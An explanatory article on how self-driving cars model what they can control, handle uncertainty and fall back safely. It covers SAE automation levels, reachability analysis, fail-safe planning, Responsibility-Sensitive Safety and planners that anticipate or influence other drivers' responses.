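# How autonomous vehicles model what they can control and decline to act when uncertain

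## What must a self-driving car know about its surroundings, and what can it do when it does not know?

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, can do some or all of its own driving. Engineers experimented with radio-controlled cars in the 1920s, and from the 1980s research groups in the United States and Germany built vehicles that steered using cameras. In 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, became the first company to offer the public taxi rides with nobody at the wheel. Robotaxis now operate in a number of American and Chinese cities, where each service runs within an area and conditions chosen by its operator.

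An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International and widely used by regulators and manufacturers, divides that task into six jobs: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and indicators. The task does not include deciding where to go or when to leave.

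Most self-driving systems work in a sequence of steps, repeated many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw readings. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed, and locates the car on its map. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next several seconds. A planner then picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. Some newer designs replace several of these steps with one neural network, which still has to solve the same problems internally. Errors in one step affect the steps after it. If perception misses a cyclist, the planner can choose a path that runs into the cyclist. Later steps therefore need both the best guess from earlier steps and a measure of how reliable it is.

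### Who acts when the system reaches its limits

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The three most debated levels differ mainly in who must act when the system can no longer handle the driving.

At Level 2 the system steers and manages speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when needed. The system does only part of the driving task, so it is not an ADS. At Level 3 an ADS does all of the driving under defined conditions. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must resume driving when the system tells them to, which is called a takeover request. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Mercedes-Benz offered a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams, at up to 40 miles per hour, until January 2026. At Level 4 nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over, because the ADS can bring the vehicle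 to a safe state. Waymo's robotaxis are a familiar example, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses them to explain the scale.

SAE International changed its short labels for the levels in September 2026 to make this plainer. In its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the label for Level 3 includes "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", and the label for Level 4 includes "human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

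An automation level describes a system's design. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish it from outside. The level specifies who is supposed to act, even if that person is unable to. For example, a person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the one who must take over.

The limits mostly come from the operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, traffic and time conditions for which the manufacturer designed the automated driving system (ADS). One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The manufacturer fixes the ODD in advance, and the ADS has to detect while driving when the vehicle is about to leave it. Leaving the ODD or a serious fault in the ADS or the vehicle can trigger the fallback,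 which is the response by the ADS or a person when the ADS can no longer perform the driving task normally.

At Level 3, the fallback may simply be a person who takes over and keeps driving. At Level 4, the fallback aims to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC), a stable state that is usually a stop, through a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). Both terms are still changing. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such rules, lists it as number 185. In May, an amendment to the draft had replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The newer wording is a weaker claim and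 probably a more accurate one, since a car stopped in traffic is not at the lowest possible risk.

An automated driving system (ADS) can also receive remote assistance, in which a person outside the vehicle gives it advice or confirmation while it continues to drive. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the ADS to proceed. If the assistant steered and braked the car instead, that would be remote driving, which places different demands on the radio link.

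### One street and three kinds of surroundings

After heavy rain, a self-driving car might come up behind a delivery truck parked in its lane, on a street with one lane in each direction. Engineers call the car whose decisions are under discussion the ego vehicle. To get past the truck, the ego vehicle would have to use the oncoming lane, where another car is approaching. Just beyond the truck is a junction where a power cut has left the traffic signal dark. Brown water covers part of the road beside the truck, and its depth is not visible.

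The ego vehicle has different degrees of control over these things. Its speed and path are controllable because its commands determine them, within physical limits. Its indicators, its horn and the place where it waits are also controllable. The oncoming car is influenceable. Its driver may slow down on seeing the ego vehicle edge out, or may speed up to close the gap, but the driver makes that decision. The water and the dark signal are beyond reach, because the ego vehicle cannot drain the street or restore the power. "Beyond reach" means only that the vehicle cannot change a thing. It can still easily avoid many such things, including the water.

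The car cannot move the truck itself, but if someone is in the cab, sounding the horn might get them to move it.

This division is a way to organize work from control theory, machine learning, safety engineering and regulation, and no standard uses it. It groups the car's own motion with its surroundings, which is not strictly correct. "Controllable" here covers only what the vehicle's own commands determine. SAE International strongly discourages speaking loosely of a driver or a system "having control", because the word has separate legal, technical and popular meanings, and asks anyone who uses it to define it.

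To make the distinction exact, let *u* be the commands the ego vehicle might issue over the next few seconds, and let *h* be everything it has observed so far.

- The vehicle's own next state follows from its present state *x* and its commands, *x′ = f(x, u)*, apart from small errors that come from the tyres and the road.
- For the future *y* of the oncoming car there is only a probability, *p(y | h, u)*, and it shifts when the ego vehicle considers a different *u*.
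- For the water and the signal, *z*, the commands drop out: *p(z | h, u) = p(z | h)*. The forecast is the same whatever the ego vehicle does.

A planner that misjudges what it can control or influence can make bad driving decisions. If it leaves its own control inputs, *u*, out of its forecast for an oncoming car, it treats that car as something it cannot influence, and may wait behind a truck for a gap that no driver will open unprompted. If it assumes that its own commands determine how the other car responds, it will pull out and count on the other driver to brake.

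Things can also move between the three kinds, sometimes within a second. If the oncoming driver is looking at a phone, edging out has no effect on the oncoming car until the driver notices the ego vehicle, so the car is temporarily beyond reach. A horn may bring it back within influence. At 50 kilometres per hour a car covers almost 14 metres every second, so a driver who sees the ego vehicle very late has no time for a useful response. The ego vehicle's own path stops being controllable if its tyres lose their grip on the water.

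Technology can more permanently change what a vehicle can influence. A vehicle cannot influence an ordinary traffic signal, but it could influence one that accepts requests by radio, which might hold its green light as the vehicle approaches. On the street with the power cut, the signal's radio would probably not work either. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) defines terms for vehicles that cooperate with others in performing the driving task, and does not assume any particular communications protocol.

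### Two ways of not knowing

A vehicle may know that it cannot control the water without knowing how deep it is. Researchers distinguish between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or chance in the world. More or better data could reduce the first, but more training data would not remove the second.

The dark signal is mainly an epistemic problem. A perception network is trained on pictures of traffic signals in which one lamp is nearly always lit, so it may fail to detect an unlit signal and let the car enter the junction as though it had priority. Training on enough labelled pictures of unlit signals would greatly reduce this problem. A gap between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift.

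The uncertainty about the oncoming driver is mainly aleatoric. Suppose that six in ten drivers give way in encounters at the same speed and distance. A model that has learned this rate perfectly still cannot predict whether this driver will give way. Another million recordings would make the 60 per cent estimate more precise without reducing the uncertainty about this particular driver.

Uncertainty about the water's depth is harder to classify. To a camera, a brown puddle five centimetres deep can look just like one of fifty. If the network was trained on few images of flooded streets, some of its uncertainty is epistemic. Once it has learned everything it can from such images, any remaining uncertainty counts as aleatoric for that camera, even though a person could measure the depth with a stick. An accurate map of the road's height would reduce this uncertainty, and so would watching another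 car drive through. The division between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends on the information the model receives, as well as on the world.

The vehicle can handle the oncoming driver's unpredictability by leaving room for both outcomes, as long as the 60 per cent estimate is about right. A gap in the model's knowledge is more dangerous, because the model may give a wrong answer with high confidence, and its output then gives the vehicle no reason to leave extra room.

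### Ways to decline

When the ADS judges that it should not continue as planned, it can decline, and there are milder and stronger ways to do so:

- It can slow down, which gives the sensors longer to look and shortens the distance the vehicle needs to stop.
- It can refuse a single manoeuvre, such as the pass around the truck, and wait or take another street.
- It can refuse a trip before the trip begins, for instance because a flood warning puts the route outside its ODD.
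- It can ask a remote assistant whether the truck is parked or merely queuing for the junction.
- At Level 3, it can issue a takeover request to the person in the driver's seat.
- It can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre that ends out of the way of traffic, at the kerb or on a hard shoulder.
- It can stop in its lane, which is quick and needs no free space at the roadside.

Even mature self-driving technology will need a way to handle conditions it cannot drive in. Level 5, the top of the scale, is for a system that can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could, and SAE International still expects such a system to stop driving in some conditions. Its examples are a white-out snowstorm, glare ice and a flooded road, where the vehicle might pull over and wait for conditions to change.

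All of these choices carry some danger. If the ego vehicle continues past the truck, it may meet the oncoming car head-on, stall in the water or enter the junction in front of someone who also has no signal to follow. If it stops, a following driver may run into it, and because the truck already blocks the lane, it may hold up an ambulance. Stopping behind the truck is tolerable, but halfway past it, in the oncoming lane, is about the worst place to stop, so a system that becomes uncertain only after it starts to pass has already lost its better options.

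The choice is therefore a comparison of risks. SAE International allows the state a vehicle ends up in to depend on the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. It does not specify how to estimate those risks, and it notes in the 2026 revision that the document is not a safety standard or a guide to safe operation. Designers have to make the estimates themselves, often with the same poor information that made the vehicle uncertain. The conditions that cause uncertainty can also make stopping more dangerous. Rain that hides the road ahead from the cameras also hides the stopped car from the driver behind, and a power cut that turns off a traffic signal may well have turned off the street lamps.

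## What can the car itself control?

A car can choose to stop only while it still has room to do so. Suppose it is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) and can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2. In two seconds it will be between 22 and 34 metres further along the road, and no command can make it travel only 15 metres or as far as 40 in that time.

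That range is a simple example of a forward reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in at a given time. A state usually includes the vehicle's speed and heading as well as its position. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), gives a definition that amounts to this:

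*R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) is in X₀, and u(s) is in U for every s from 0 to t }*

*X₀* is the set of states the car might be in now. It contains more than one state because the car's estimates of its position and speed are never exact. *U* is the set of commands *u* that the car can physically carry out.

### The point of no return

A vehicle can enter a state from which it will eventually collide with something, whatever path it then follows. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, call this an inevitable collision state. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour towards a large wall two metres away, too close for any steering or braking to prevent a crash.

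The faster a car is moving, the more distance it needs to brake for an obstacle. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour and 48 metres from 100. The distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to speed. With the limits and reaction times that Pek set for a BMW test car, braking for a stationary obstacle from 15 metres per second takes about 33 metres, while swerving into the next lane takes about 19. At 5 metres per second, braking takes less distance than swerving.

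A planner therefore has to account for what happens after its plan ends. Pek gives the example of a collision-free path that ends at high speed just short of roadworks. To rule out such plans, Pek requires each emergency plan to end in an invariably safe set, a set of states from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. The obvious way for a car to do that is to stop where stopping is permitted and stay there.

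In principle, the set of safe states can be computed backwards from the car standing behind a stopped vehicle. The computation finds every state from which the car could have arrived there without a collision, then repeats from those states. This is too slow to do while driving, so Pek uses a shortcut that counts a state as safe if the car has enough room either to brake behind the vehicle ahead or to swerve around it. The shortcut leaves out some safe states, which restricts what the car can do but does not weaken the guarantee.

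"Safe" here is partly a legal idea. Pek counts a car stopped at the end of a queue as safe because the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, forbids the drivers behind from running into it, although some will do so anyway.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A more general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, treats driving as a game between two players. One player picks the car's commands *u* and tries to avoid a collision. The other picks the disturbances *d*, such as a gust of wind, a slippery patch or another vehicle's movements, and tries to cause one. Let *l(x)* be the safety margin in state *x*, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative once the two overlap. The value of a state is then

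*V(x) = max over u, min over d, min over time s, of l(x(s))*

*V* is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it responds as well as possible to the worst disturbances. If *V* is positive, the car can stay safe under any disturbance within the assumed limits. If *V* is negative, some disturbance can force a collision. When there are no disturbances, a negative *V* means the car is in an inevitable collision state.

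In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) let the second player see the car's current command before choosing a disturbance. Real disturbances such as rain don't respond to the car's commands, but a guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for each command.

A car approaching a wall at 10 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 12 metres from the wall, its present margin is 12 metres but its value is −0.5, so it will crash. At 15 metres, the value is 2.5 and it can stop. If the road surface varies so that braking could be anywhere from 3 to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 16.7 metres in the worst case. The value at 15 metres then falls to −1.7, and the same state no longer counts as safe. How much the car can control therefore depends partly on the road surface, which it cannot influence.

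Computers find *V* by working backwards in small steps. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the version without disturbances, *V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }*, where *x′* is the next state. The value of a state is the lower of its own margin and the value of the best state the car can reach next. The calculation also gives the safest command, so it can serve as a safety filter. Another planner drives the car until the value drops to a chosen threshold, and then the safest command takes over. Control barrier functions enforce a similar limit, which engineers can tighten as uncertainty grows.

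The classic calculation is hard to scale because it stores a value for every point on a grid of states. With 100 steps per variable, a car described by four variables needs 100 million points. Adding a second car with four variables of its own raises that to 10 quadrillion. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some problems into smaller ones, but a busy junction is far too large for the classic calculation.

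### Planning with an emergency exit

Matthias Althoff's research group at TUM reduced the computation needed by calculating where other road users could go and checking one proposed plan for the car against the result. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes an earlier test of this kind of checking on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The space other road users might occupy grows quickly the further ahead the car predicts, so a plan several seconds long will often cross some of it. If the planner treats all of that space as blocked, the car may hardly move.

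Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, deal with this by checking only the first part of the plan and attaching an emergency manoeuvre to it. The procedure repeats throughout the drive:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The safety software computes every position that each of them could legally reach over the next few seconds.
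3. It finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still get to safety.
4. From that moment it plans an emergency manoeuvre, by braking or swerving, that avoids all of those positions and ends in an invariably safe state.
5. If it finds one, the car may follow the proposed path up to that moment. If it does not, the car keeps to the last plan that passed, including the emergency manoeuvre at its end.

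The proof is by induction. The car begins at a standstill, which is safe. After that it always has a plan that has passed the check, so failing to find a new one does not put it in danger. It can also abandon an emergency manoeuvre as soon as a new plan passes.

The second step, set-based prediction, combines simple physics with traffic rules. In Pek's version, other drivers may accelerate and brake up to a fixed limit, exceed the speed limit by a set factor, and change into a lane going the same way. They may not reverse, leave the road, tailgate the ego vehicle or speed up while it is overtaking. The software represents each road user with a simplified model that can move more freely than the real one. The computed region is therefore somewhat too big, but it is quick to calculate and certain to contain every movement the rules allow. If someone visibly breaks a rule, the software stops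 applying that rule to that person.

On the street with the parked truck, this would solve the worst problem before the car moved. Stopping in the oncoming lane should not count as an invariably safe state, so the car could start to pass only while it could still drop back behind the truck. It could continue beyond that point only if it could finish passing before any legally driven oncoming car arrived.

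### Results on a test track and in recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series over two days in August 2018, on a closed site in weather from heavy rain to sunshine. The obstacles were foam dummies, and the moving cars and pedestrian movements were simulated. In some runs they replaced the normal planner with one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. This planner drove the BMW towards a foam car at about 10 metres per second without reacting to it, and the emergency manoeuvre stopped the BMW just short of the foam car. When a simulated car cut in about 45 metres ahead and braked hard, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW avoided a collision in all 127 runs.

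A safety system could avoid collisions by braking constantly, so how often it intervenes also matters. Pek and Althoff recorded four afternoon drives in March 2019 on a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. A person drove, and the software checked the driving afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, the software found an emergency manoeuvre in 6,056 of 6,157 checks, or 98.36 per cent. The researchers judged 47 of the 101 failures justified. In 26 of these the driver was too close to the car in front, in 18 uncertainty about the surroundings was too high, and in 3 a pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road. The other 54 were false alarms, caused mostly by missing right-of-way rules in the software and sometimes by numerical errors in the solver. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30 per cent.

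These are encouraging figures, though from a single route, and the software never had the wheel in real traffic.

Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Althoff presented the approach in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, they built simulations from data recorded on test drives in Munich, and the software looked three to six seconds ahead. Althoff reports that the software prevented accidents without making the car drive worse.

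Pek's thesis describes three scenes recorded in the Munich area. In the first, the car waited to turn left until a cyclist had passed, then turned ahead of an oncoming car. In the second, a lane change in dense traffic, the software always had an emergency manoeuvre ready but never had to use it. In the third, a pedestrian looking at a phone walked into the road, and the car slowed down in time.

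Pek also replaced the planner with one that ignored all other road users. The car still made the left turn safely, braking at up to 6 metres per second squared, and still avoided the pedestrian. This is probably the most useful finding, because it means safety need not depend on the quality of the main planner. However, the scenes were recordings, so the people in them could not react to the simulated car.

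Pek's rules forbid pedestrians from crossing in front of passing vehicles, so in the pedestrian scene the prediction would normally have had this pedestrian staying on the pavement. Pek removed the rule for this pedestrian beforehand to anticipate the crossing, and suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions. The car's safety would then depend on that module detecting the phone in time.

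### What the sensors cannot see

All of this concerns road users the car has detected. There could also be a pedestrian hidden behind the truck on the flooded street, or a car around the bend beyond it. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extends the method to hidden areas by treating them as possibly occupied. The software places an imaginary road user at the edge of the sensors' view, allows it any legal speed, and computes where it could go, just as it would for a real one. As the car moves forward and its sensors show that a stretch of road is empty, the software removes the imaginary road user from that stretch.

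The distance a car can see limits how fast it can safely drive. If it can see 20 metres of road, takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop for a stationary object from up to about 39 kilometres per hour. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, the limit falls to about 34 kilometres per hour. A bend might also hide an oncoming car in the same lane. If that car is driving at the same speed and brakes equally well, each car has only half the distance to stop, and the dry-road limit falls to about 26 kilometres per hour.

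Designers still have to decide which hidden hazards the car should allow for. A child could be behind any parked van, but a car that allowed for a sprinting child behind every one would have to drive very slowly down most residential streets. Pek's test-track settings assumed a top pedestrian speed of 2 metres per second, which is a brisk walk and slower than people can run.

### How much room to leave behind another car

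*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of rules about which assumptions are reasonable, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot stop them all from hitting it. RSS aims for the car never to cause a crash and to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes.

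The best-known rule sets the gap to the car in front. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the ego vehicle is speeding up. Let *v* be the ego vehicle's speed and *w* the speed of the car in front. During its response time *ρ*, the ego vehicle may accelerate at up to *a*.

- While reacting, the ego vehicle covers *vρ + ½aρ²* and reaches a speed of *v + aρ*.
- It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and needs at most *(v + aρ)² / 2b* to stop.
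- The car in front brakes at no more than *B*, so it travels at least *w² / 2B* before it stops.

The gap between them is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped, so it is enough to check those two moments. The gap at the start, plus the distance the front car travels, must exceed the distance the ego vehicle travels. The minimum gap is therefore

*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B*

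or zero if the result is negative. Take both cars at 15 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of up to 8 for the car in front. The ego vehicle can count on braking at 4 on a dry road and, in this example, 3 on a wet one.

| | Dry road (*b* = 4) | Wet road (*b* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance while reacting | 7.75 m | 7.75 m |
| Ego vehicle's braking distance | 32.0 m | 42.7 m |
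| Front car's braking distance | 14.1 m | 14.1 m |
| Minimum gap | 25.7 m | 36.4 m |

The wet-road figure still uses 8 for the front car's braking, in case that car has much better tyres or is on a drier patch. If the gap falls below *d*, the ego vehicle must brake at *b* or harder after its response time, until the gap is at least *d* again or the vehicle has stopped. As long as it does this, and the car in front brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse, the ego vehicle cannot hit that car from behind.

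*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports using theorem-proving software to prove the rules for distance along the lane. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes the general structure as one of assumptions and guarantees, in which the theorem guarantees safety only if the assumptions hold.

For two cars heading towards each other, the RSS formula adds up the stopping distances of both. Suppose the ego vehicle edges out past the truck at 5 m/s while another car approaches at 15 m/s. With a one-second response time, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 3 m/s² for the other car, the minimum gap is about 76 metres. Most of that is the other car's stopping distance. The ego vehicle controls when it pulls out, but the gap protects it only if the other driver brakes.

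### Where the guarantees stop

A proof that a following gap is safe holds only if the ego vehicle can brake as hard as the proof assumes. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps the dry-road gap of 25.7 metres, but the road is wetter than estimated and the vehicle can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle will hit it at 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres per hour. The formula is still correct, but the braking rate used in it was wrong. Friction is hard to measure before the car brakes, so a careful designer would assume a low value in rain and accept the longer gap.

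Sensing is another weak point. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects an obstacle as soon as it comes into view, and their software computes no future positions for anyone the sensors miss. Measurement error is easier to handle, because the software can start from a range of possible positions and speeds. Neither method determines how deep the brown water beside the truck is, so another part of the system has to decide whether to treat it as an obstacle.

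The assumptions about other people are perhaps the hardest to defend. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other road users to follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. But their own guarantee covers only legal behaviour, a condition repeated in the publisher's press release on the 2020 study, *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*. Their software adjusts once someone breaks a rule, but by then it may be too late.

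The less a car assumes about how other people will drive, the stronger its safety guarantee, but the more slowly it must travel. If *B* were infinite, the RSS formula would treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the dry-road gap would grow from 25.7 metres to almost 40. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because setting them means deciding what drivers may expect of one another. That seems right, since no calculation can determine how much risk a society will accept to keep traffic moving.

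### "Controllability" in ISO 26262

Car engineers also use "controllability" in a different sense. ISO 26262 is the international standard for hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how controllable it is. Controllability here means how likely the people involved, including the driver, pedestrians and other drivers, are to avert the harm by acting in time. At level C1, at least 99 per cent of them could normally avert the harm, at C2 at least 90 per cent, and at C3 fewer than 90 per cent.

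The three ratings together determine how strict the development process must be, on a scale from A to D. For a fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation, a rating of C1 leads to level B and C3 to level D.

A car with no driver loses most of this protection. If the brakes of an ordinary car weaken, the driver can press harder, change down a gear or steer away, but a passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't. A pedestrian might still get out of the way, but designers can rarely count on that, so the cautious rating is C3. Backup brakes, backup steering and the car's own fallback then have to do what the driver would have done.

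Even a car built to level D can drive into something while every component works perfectly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this point when they distinguish functional safety, which concerns faults, from what they call nominal safety, which is whether the car makes safe decisions when nothing is broken. Reachable sets and RSS address nominal safety.

### Reachability with learned components

Neural networks can avoid the enormous grids of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability by learning to estimate *V* from examples. A trained network gives an answer almost at once, but its estimate can be wrong. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) warns that a learned safe set may include unsafe states, and proposes a network designed so that a mathematical solver can check it after training.

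Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, instead design a network whose errors tend to make the robot too cautious. They work on robots in general, where the calculation has to be redone whenever the obstacles move. Training a single network on many layouts avoids this, but that network may wrongly label a state safe in a rare layout, without warning. Jang and Xiao's network looks only at nearby obstacles, because they define the safety margin so that anything beyond a known distance cannot affect the answer. For a car, it is better to err toward caution, within reason, because a missed danger can kill someone, while a false alarm causes some delay.

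Other researchers also learn the motion model. They compute *V* inside a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. This lets them work directly from camera images and cover failures that are hard to express as a distance. But if the world model wrongly predicts that the car will grip a flooded road as well as a dry one, *V* will be wrong too. *When World Models Lie* addresses this problem. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) pairs a learned filter with a statistical method that adjusts its error margins according to recent mistakes. This method needs some mistakes to learn from, and the first one could be a crash.

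A network can also make the decisions without taking part in the safety check. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model suggests actions, such as following the car ahead or changing lane, and reachability analysis tests whether the car can do them safely. The system computes fail-safe plans in parallel. On a motorway, such a plan might end by handing over to a cruise controller that has been proved to keep a safe distance. The language model can then make a poor suggestion without causing a crash, provided that the system's prediction of other drivers covers what they actually do.

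## How do planners treat road users they can influence but not command?

The fail-safe software on the BMW had to avoid every place another driver could legally reach, whatever the ego vehicle did. This approach suits emergency manoeuvres but works poorly in heavy traffic. Many ordinary planners have a milder form of this weakness. They predict what everyone else will do and then look for a path around them, so they treat a driver who would have made room as another moving obstacle.

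### The freezing robot problem

When its surroundings are complex enough, as in a dense crowd, a robot that plans this way may rate every path forward as unsafe and stop. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the "freezing robot" problem.

Growing uncertainty is part of the cause. If a robot's estimate of a pedestrian's velocity could be wrong by half a metre per second in any direction, after four seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle four metres across. A few such circles will block a corridor. More accurate prediction shrinks the circles, and many researchers worked on improving it.

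Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that accurate forecasts alone cannot solve the problem. When people walk towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of each person's path shows no gap. They might well step aside for the robot, but forecasting each person separately leaves out that response. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise attributes the problem to both spreading uncertainty and the lack of a model of cooperation.

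Trautman compared robot planners over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. The best one predicted the robot's path and everyone else's together, assuming that they would all make room for one another. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, it did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without that assumption behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best one.

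Cars that treat people as obstacles have the same problem. According to *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), they may never get to merge on a highway, or may get stuck at four-way stops. But if a car wrongly predicts that someone will make room, it can kill them, whereas a bump from a slow robot in a dining hall does little harm.

### Planning through the other driver's response

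Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put the other driver's response inside the planning problem. As before, *x* is the present state and *u* the ego vehicle's commands, while *uₕ* stands for the other driver's. *R* and *Rₕ* are rewards, which score how well things turn out for each of them. The method solves one optimisation inside another:

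*response(x, u) = arg max over uₕ, of Rₕ(x, u, uₕ)*

*plan(x) = arg max over u, of R(x, u, response(x, u))*

"Arg max" means the choice with the highest score. The first line gives the other driver's best response to a given plan, and the second gives the plan that scores highest for the ego vehicle when the other driver responds that way. The reward *Rₕ* comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain recorded driving.

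The planner improves its plan in small steps, so it needs to know how the score changes with *u*:

*dR/du = ∂R/∂u + (∂R/∂uₕ) · (∂uₕ/∂u)*

The first term is the direct effect of the ego vehicle's commands, and the second is their effect through the other driver. Without the second term, the planner treats the other car's path as fixed, as older planners do. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, derives the missing piece from the fact that the slope of *Rₕ* is zero at the driver's best reply. The slope has to stay zero when *u* shifts a little, which gives

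*∂uₕ/∂u = −(∂²Rₕ/∂uₕ²)⁻¹ · ∂²Rₕ/∂uₕ∂u*

The other driver reacts strongly if the autonomous car's move changes what they gain by braking, and weakly if they would lose a lot by changing course. The car carries out only the first step of its plan, then plans again.

Sadigh had ten licensed drivers share the road with an automated car in a simple simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view from above. In the control runs, the car's reward covered speed and avoiding collisions. In the other runs, Sadigh added a term for a particular effect on the driver. When the term penalised the driver's speed, the car merged in front of them and they slowed down. When it rewarded moving the driver sideways, the car straddled two lanes and they moved into the third. At a crossroads, the car backed up slightly, and more drivers went first than in the control runs. All three effects were statistically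 significant, and nobody had programmed the manoeuvres by hand.

The study shows that a planner can change what people do. It provides much less evidence about whether that makes traffic safer, since the added rewards were for changing people's behavior. Sadigh also notes that the method handles only one other driver and would not work well against an adversary.

Drivers differ as well, and a single learned *Rₕ* cannot fit all of them. Sadigh's next version keeps a probability for each type of driver, *θ*, and updates it after every reaction:

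*new p(θ) ∝ p(θ) · P(uₕ | x, u, θ)*

Suppose the car starts by assigning a 50 per cent probability to another driver being attentive and 50 per cent to the driver being distracted. Suppose also that nudging towards the next lane makes 80 per cent of attentive drivers brake, but only 10 per cent of distracted ones. If the driver brakes, the probability that they are attentive rises to 89 per cent. If they don't, it falls to 18 per cent. If the car had stayed in the middle of its lane, both types of driver would have carried on much as before, so it would have learned little.

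Sadigh's planner therefore gets a reward for reducing its uncertainty, and it nudges, brakes lightly or inches forward to see how the other driver reacts. In a test with eight people, who watched the road in some runs and played a phone game in others, the probing car identified their state more accurately than one that only observed. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that probing also improved efficiency. The method is still uncomfortable, because distracted drivers are the most important to identify and the least able to react to the probe. In the simulator, the car did back off once a driver seemed distracted.

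### Driving as a game

The nested optimisation assumes that the other driver knows the ego vehicle's plan and only adapts to it. Real drivers can see only what a car has done so far, and they try to influence it in return. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) models this interaction as a game in which each side can react to the other at every step.

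Such a game takes too long to solve in full detail, so Fisac and colleagues split it in two. A strategic planner covers the next five seconds in half-second steps, using a crude model of how the cars move. It works backwards from the end, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and stores a value *V* for each state. A tactical planner then plans the next half second in detail and adds *V* to its score, which favors positions with better outcomes over the longer game.

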